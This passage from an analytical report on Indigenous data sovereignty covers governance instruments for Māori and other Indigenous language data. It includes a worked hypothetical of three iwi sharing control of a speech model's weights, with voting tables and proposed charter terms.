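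The authors also overlap. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media contributed to the Council's paper. Ben Hutchinson, who wrote the Australian interview study with two others, also helped write Barrowcliffe, Hutchinson and colleagues' *Envisioning Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander AI Futures Communique* (2025), which followed a gathering of more than forty people in Sydney. Carlson and Worrell contributed to it too. The agreement among these documents about Indigenous control therefore partly reflects agreement within a small network. That network includes people who have thought hard about the subject, but a company should not treat each document as an independent opinion.

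Leaders may be speaking for members who have not yet formed a view. In a study of Cherokee Nation citizens, 74% of participants knew little or nothing about AI, according to Anadisgoi. Their elected government still had to write a policy because employees were already using AI note-taking programs. People who support a policy without ever having used AI could change their minds once they have, so it would make sense for the nation to ask again in a few years.

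The largest gap in the published results is that few questions make people choose between control over their data and a better or earlier tool. Nearly everyone favours community control when they give up nothing for it, and most learners would accept a free translator if nobody mentioned the data. A survey could ask, for example, whether members would prefer a good dictation tool from a large company next year, with no say over the recordings, or a weaker one in three years that their own nation runs. A beginner with no speaker nearby and an elder whose voice is on the recordings might well answer differently, so the survey should also record each respondent's relationship to the language and the recordings.

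## Applying settlement designs to a language model

Researchers and Indigenous organisations have proposed several instruments for language data, but most of them don't cover models trained on that data, and few bind anyone who has not agreed to them. The river boards, by contrast, have the backing of statutes and regulators. A community that wants to use their designs to control a model needs another way to make developers comply.

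### Instruments for language data

Te Kāhui Raraunga, the operational arm of a group of iwi leaders who work on data, published the most detailed proposal in New Zealand, *Māori Data Governance Model* (Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues, 2023). It explains how public agencies should collect, store, share and return Māori data, which it defines broadly enough to include recordings of te reo Māori. The Model makes free, prior and informed consent the basis for using such data, a stricter test than the one in New Zealand's Privacy Act. It also suggests a chief Māori data steward who could hold agencies to account, and warns that without the right powers the Model could become only voluntary guidance.

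The Model has so far stayed voluntary. The New Zealand Government's *Māori data* page calls it a key resource for agencies, but *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand* (West, 2025) finds that agencies treat Māori frameworks as optional. West describes a test in which researchers derived 24 criteria from the Model and applied them to the country's COVID-19 contact-tracing app, which met 7, partly met 8 and failed 9. The app was about three years older than the Model, so its builders could not have followed the Model, but the test shows that the Model is specific enough for an audit. The government's advice to companies, *Māori Data and AI* on data.govt.nz, introduces at a high level what Māori data is and why it matters before a company trains a model on it.

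Licences can bind private users. Karaitiana Taiuru, the ethicist who compared data to land, has drafted five licences for Māori data. With ready-made terms, a family or an iwi can spend less on a lawyer and state its conditions before anyone copies a recording. Someone still has to find and pursue people who ignore the terms, as with Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga License.

Two African initiatives add a distinction between users. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, developed by lawyers and language researchers largely at the University of Pretoria, gives users in Africa and other developing countries easy terms, while users elsewhere are expected to give something back to the community. The Esethu framework, also from South Africa, combines a community licence with an isiXhosa speech dataset, and licence income is meant to fund more data collection. Both initiatives are meant to keep the best-equipped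 companies from gaining most, as they usually do when data is released openly. But a large foreign company might apply through a local subsidiary, so such a licence needs to define "local user" carefully.

Traditional Knowledge Labels, from the organisation Local Contexts, let a community give notice of how a recording should be used, for example that it is not for commercial use or that people should hear it only in a certain season. The labels are not binding by themselves, but they help with the tracking problem that Brown and colleagues found in universities. However, when a developer cuts a labelled interview into 30-second training samples, each sample has the label only if the developer copies it there, and the finished weights will not contain it.

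UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre in New York, have promoted data commons, in which a community decides collectively how others may use its data and shares in the benefits. The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* announced six months of training and mentoring for five or six teams, who would finish with proposals to show funders. In *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Verhulst, Harris and colleagues call data commons a "middle path" to self-determination.

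The three organisations also met in New York in September 2026. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) points out that neither the meeting nor the programme creates a binding framework, and that a technology company took part alongside the communities that should be setting the terms. Applicants to the programme have to show "institutional or community support", so they could qualify with a university's letter and no mandate from the speakers. However, the New Commons Incubator form includes a promise that the partners will not collect or store data about the communities, so joining does not mean giving up custody.

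| Instrument | Decision right it offers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Māori Data Governance Model | Management and exclusion, if agencies adopt it | Nobody yet |
| Taiuru's licences | Exclusion, and conditions on use | People who accept the licence |
| Nwulite Obodo and Esethu | Conditions that differ between users, and a return for the community | People who accept the licence |
| Traditional Knowledge Labels | None; they state what the community expects | Nobody, unless an archive or contract adopts them |
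| Data commons | Whatever its own rules provide | Those who join or sign |

### What a river has and a model lacks

Like Taiuru, Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku Media compares data to land, and warns in IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* that a people without control of its data will be "landless in the digital world". The comparison works quite well for an archive of tapes, which someone can hold and lock away, but less well for a trained model.

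Inspectors can visit a factory's pipe on the Waikato River because the river stays in one place, and Parliament could work through councils that already issued permits. Training a speech model requires no permit. The developer may be a foreign company that has never signed an agreement with an iwi or the Crown, and it can run the model on a machine that no inspector will see.

The reasons for sharing authority differ too. Somebody must balance the claims of people who depend on the same river, because water used by one factory is unavailable to another and what the factories discharge affects towns downstream. One person's use of a speech model does not reduce what is available to others, and most people who live near an iwi will never need its model. This weakens the case for giving outsiders half the seats on a board.

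The Whanganui settlement's protection of the river's name would also work well for a language model. A similar rule, or in some cases a registered trade mark, could stop a company from selling a model as "the voice of" an iwi without the iwi's agreement. Copies of the model would still work, but their sellers could not claim the iwi's approval.

### Substitutes for a permit

Custody of the weights is the closest substitute for a council's permit, because whoever holds the only copy can refuse everyone else access. The location of the machine matters less than who runs it. Kukutai and colleagues warn that American law enforcement can require American companies to hand over data stored in New Zealand. An iwi that rents a server from one of these companies therefore has weaker custody than an iwi with its own computer.

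Unreleased archives give iwi control at an earlier stage. A museum or broadcaster that will not release tapes without the iwi's consent can keep a developer from getting the best evidence of an older dialect. Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, has accepted part of this principle in its AI policy, which recognises requirements for Māori data governance as implicit in the museum's existing principles (Te Papa, 2025). Withholding recordings gives iwi less control as developers come to need fewer of them.

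Conditions on public funding can bind people who hold neither the archive nor the model weights. A research funder could make an agreement with iwi a condition of a grant, to be met before the university hires anyone. New Zealand's open research policy allows such a condition. According to Kukutai and colleagues, the policy requires open publication of peer-reviewed work but accepts that Indigenous data sovereignty may prevent researchers from releasing the data.

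Government purchasing may influence foreign companies that ignore a letter from an iwi. A ministry buying Māori captions, for example, could require the supplier to disclose its training sources. Russell McVeagh's *Release of public sector AI framework* notes that the January 2025 framework is non-binding, so each buyer currently decides whether to set such conditions. Ministers could change that without a new statute. Kukutai and colleagues point to a power in the Public Service Act to set data standards that departments must follow. In 2023 there were four, covering dates of birth, names, street addresses, and gender and sex. Another could cover Māori data, though it would bind only departments and would not affect companies that never sell to them.

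A statute could bind those companies. Kukutai and colleagues want a law specifically for Māori data, and cite the Whanganui Act as an example of New Zealand legislating in a new way. Making a model a legal person would achieve little, because its representative could sue but would still have to show that the defendant had broken some law. Attaching duties to what companies do in New Zealand, such as selling a Māori speech service or using an iwi's name, would be more useful. A company could still train its model in California, but would have to comply before selling the service to New Zealanders. Parliament could later repeal the statute, which is a good reason to keep custody of the weights as well.

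### An illustration: one model and three iwi

In this hypothetical case with invented numbers, a university has fine-tuned an open speech recognition model on 300 hours of recordings, 100 from each of three iwi, called northern, central and southern here. Because the original model is open, nobody in the case controls it. The university and the iwi have to decide who controls the fine-tuned weights, and they are considering three designs.

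- An advisory panel has two members from each iwi. The university holds the weights and makes the decisions.
- An equal board has five iwi members and five from the university. The university holds the weights but has signed a contract to follow the board's decisions.
- A guardianship body has two members from each iwi and three from the university. It is a separate trust and holds the only copy of the weights.

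The equal board has the same numbers of members as the Waikato River Authority, and the guardianship body has the same numbers as Te Urewera Board. The Authority never votes, but a board for a model could choose to vote. Five seats do not divide evenly among three iwi, so the northern and southern iwi have two each and the central iwi has one.

A simple majority means more than half the votes, so a tied motion fails. If everyone votes, an 80% rule requires eight votes on the equal board and eight on the guardianship body, as it does at Te Urewera.

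| Body and rule | Votes to pass | Votes the iwi members need from the university's | Votes the university's members need from the iwi | Votes to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal board, simple majority | 6 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Equal board, 80% | 8 of 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Guardianship body, simple majority | 5 of 9 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Guardianship body, 80% | 8 of 9 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The university can disregard the panel's vote whether the panel decides by simple majority (four of six votes) or by 80% (five votes). On the guardianship body, the voting rule matters more than how the seats are divided. A simple majority lets the six iwi members pass anything they agree on, while an 80% threshold lets any two members block a decision, including two from the university.

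Suppose the body faces three decisions. An Australian captioning company offers $150,000 a year for a copy of the weights. The university's members want to use the money to pay an engineer, but every iwi member objects. Next, a museum offers 60 hours of interviews recorded with southern elders in the 1970s. The southern iwi wants to ask the families first, while everyone else wants to add the interviews at once. Then a family asks the university to withdraw six hours of a late grandmother's speech. The iwi members support the request, but the university's members oppose it because they would have to retest the model during a school term.

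| Proposal | Advisory panel | Equal board, majority | Equal board, 80% | Guardianship body, majority | Guardianship body, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License the weights | University can sign | Fails, 5–5 | Fails, 5–5 | Fails, 3–6 | Fails, 3–6 |
| Add the museum's archive | University can add it | Passes, 8–2 | Passes, 8–2 | Passes, 7–2 | Fails, 7–2 |
| Withdraw the family's recordings | University can refuse | Fails, 5–5 | Fails, 5–5 | Passes, 6–3 | Fails, 6–3 |

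The iwi win the licence dispute under every arrangement except the panel, because a failed vote leaves the weights where they are. But half the seats on the equal board let them block a change but not make one. If the iwi wanted the licence and the university's members opposed it to protect the university's reputation, the vote would again be 5–5 and the university would win.

Attendance could also decide the vote. If two iwi members missed the meeting, the equal board would approve the licence by five votes to three under a simple majority, and the iwi would permanently lose control of a copy of the weights.

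The iwi disagree about the archive. The southern iwi loses on the equal board even under the 80% rule, because eight of the ten votes are exactly enough to pass a decision. It would also lose on the guardianship body under a simple majority, although two-thirds of the members are Indigenous, so the number of Indigenous seats does not show whether a people can protect its own elders' recordings from its neighbours. On the guardianship body, the southern iwi would be protected by the 80% rule, but only because it has two seats and two votes can block a decision.

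The outcome of the family's case depends on how the chair words the motion. The equal board splits 5–5, so any motion fails: the recordings stay in if the motion is to withdraw them, and come out if it is to keep them. The wording also decides the outcome on the guardianship body with an 80% rule, because neither the six supporters nor the three opponents can reach eight votes. A default written into the charter would in effect settle the case in advance.

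Cost is a weak reason to refuse the family. The six hours are 2% of the recordings, and retraining might take four rented graphics processors three days at $3 an hour each:

4 × 72 hours × $3 = $864

Staff would need much longer to test the new version. But retraining would not change a copy the company already had, so the licensing decision limits what any later withdrawal can achieve.

### Terms for a charter

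These results suggest what the parties should settle before anyone releases the model.

**Appointments.** Each iwi should have the same number of seats and choose its own members by its own process. At least one member from each iwi could be a fluent speaker or come from a family in the archive, since a board made up only of managers might overlook both groups. The university's members should serve fixed terms, so that a vice-chancellor cannot replace someone over a single licence. Substitutes should be able to vote in place of absent members, which would have prevented the 5–3 result.

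**Reserved decisions.** Some decisions should require specific consent rather than an ordinary vote. Adding recordings from one iwi should require that iwi's consent, and creating a synthetic voice that imitates an identifiable person should require consent from both the iwi and the person's family. Releasing or copying the weights affects everyone in the archive, so all three iwi should have to agree. West lists a right to refuse particular uses of data separately from a right to consent, and reserved decisions would put the right to refuse into practice. The guardianship body can then settle everything else by simple majority. A general 80% rule would also protect the southern iwi, but it would give any two university members a veto over the whole programme.

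**Deadlock.** The parties need a default for each kind of decision, and it should normally be the outcome that they can reverse later.

| Decision | What happens if the body cannot agree |
|---|---|
| Releasing or copying the weights | The weights stay private |
| New use through an API | No access; the applicant may try again after six months |
| Renewing an existing licence | The licence ends, after notice to its users |
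| Adding an archive | The recordings stay out of training |
| Withdrawing a family's recordings | They come out at the next retraining, within a set period |
| Annual budget | Last year's budget continues |
| Urgent security repair | Technical staff make the repair and report it |

The default on withdrawal needs care because relatives may disagree. In The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, Shedlock says that information about a family or an iwi is inherently collective and that many people hold it at once. One grandchild might want the recordings withdrawn while another wants her children to learn from them. The body could promptly remove the recordings from training and keep the originals safe while the wider family decides. If the family decides to allow their use, the engineers can add them again.

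**Funding.** A board that controls a model but not its budget can lose the model's only engineer after a single bad funding round. Suppose an engineer costs $120,000 a year, a half-time language specialist $50,000, and equipment and hosting $30,000, for a total of $200,000 a year. NYU Steinhardt reports grants of $100,000 from the challenge that preceded the data commons programme, one of which would cover about six months. The charter should therefore commit the university or its funder to several years of funding, with notice before any cut. It should also say who receives licence income, or the board will be under pressure to approve licences to pay its staff.

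**Custody.** The trust should hold the weights, the training code and the records of which recordings went into each version. Without those records, nobody can carry out a withdrawal. University staff could work on the trust's machines under contract, without taking copies. The trust might also encrypt its backup so that opening it takes keys from at least two of the three iwi. Under the equal-board design, by contrast, the university would still have the weights if it broke its promise, and the iwi would have to go to court.

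An auditor from outside the project should check the access records, test the model on each iwi's speech and confirm that withdrawn recordings have not gone back into the training data. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) reports that Te Kāhui Raraunga wants an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms that public agencies use. The auditor should understand tikanga as well as software. Taiuru's framework *He Tangata, He Karetao, He Ātārangi*, described in Waatea News' *Indigenous AI Framework Offers Path for Māori* (2026), could help with tikanga. In an opinion piece for the United Nations (2026), two researchers argue that Indigenous people should belong to the bodies that audit AI systems. If an audit finds that a customer has broken the terms, there should be a consequence, such as automatic suspension.

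**Exit.** The AI framework that RNZ describes also calls for the ability to leave a system. If the southern iwi left, it would take its 100 hours of speech, and the other two would have to retrain on the remaining 200. It should also receive its transcripts. It is harder to decide whether it may keep the weights, because the other iwi's speech also shaped them. The simplest rule is that a departing iwi takes a copy only if the others agree. If the university left, Kukutai and colleagues' account of repatriation would help. Under full repatriation, the institution deletes its own copies, except any the rights-holders let it keep, for instance as a backup. The university should also have to spend some months teaching its successor how to run the model.

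### Should the university have a vote at all?

The charter above still gives the university three seats, and many advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty would object to that. Brown and colleagues hold that sovereignty over Māori data belongs exclusively to Māori and that institutions can only support it. Māori who took part in the consultations behind the Māori Data Governance Model did not want more advisory committees. Kukutai and colleagues accept shared authority over data that the government holds, but also want a separate system outside government for data that belongs to iwi and hapū.

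The difference between a river and a language model supports the view that the iwi should own the trust, hire the university under contract, and be free to replace it. Councils and farmers had lived with the Waikato for generations before the settlement, and no settlement could have moved them away. The university is involved in the model because somebody invited it or because it had the equipment. Just as a builder does not usually get a vote on who may visit the house, the university deserves payment and credit for its work but not a vote on who may use the model.

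A community can set up a body like this without waiting for the Crown. Kāhui Rangatira (2025) is a founding order for a community data council. Custodians oversee the council's work, and its decisions follow the home people's own ways of reaching consensus. But three iwi may not share one way of reaching consensus, and sole Indigenous control would not have settled the southern iwi's dispute over the archive. The reserved decisions and defaults would therefore still be necessary.

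The usual reply is about cost and capacity, and Kukutai and colleagues themselves say that many iwi and hapū cannot afford the people and technology to hold and use their own data. Under the same assumed costs, three separate models would cost $600,000 a year, or $200,000 per iwi, while a shared one would cost each iwi about $67,000. If nobody can maintain the recogniser, the iwi will have complete authority over it, but it will gradually stop being useful and their members will turn to whatever a large company offers.

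This argument supports sharing the work more strongly than sharing the decisions. The three iwi could pool their money, or hire an independent organisation to run the model on their instructions, as Kukutai and colleagues suggest for communities that are not ready to hold returned data. They could also let the university do all the engineering without giving it a seat. In each case, the people who maintain the model would have some informal power because they could leave. A university that has no vote but employs the only qualified engineer may have more influence over a licence than one with three of the nine votes.

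Giving the university seats can therefore benefit the iwi overall if the university firmly commits money and staff, which it is more likely to do when it has some say in the result. The arrangement serves the iwi poorly if the university can cut its support and keep its seats, so the charter could remove the university's votes if it stops paying. The charter could also give the seats an end date, much as the balance on Te Urewera Board shifted to Tūhoe after three years. A trust for the speech model could begin with six iwi members and three from the university, and drop the university's seats after five years, or sooner if the iwi have trained staff who can rebuild the model without help.
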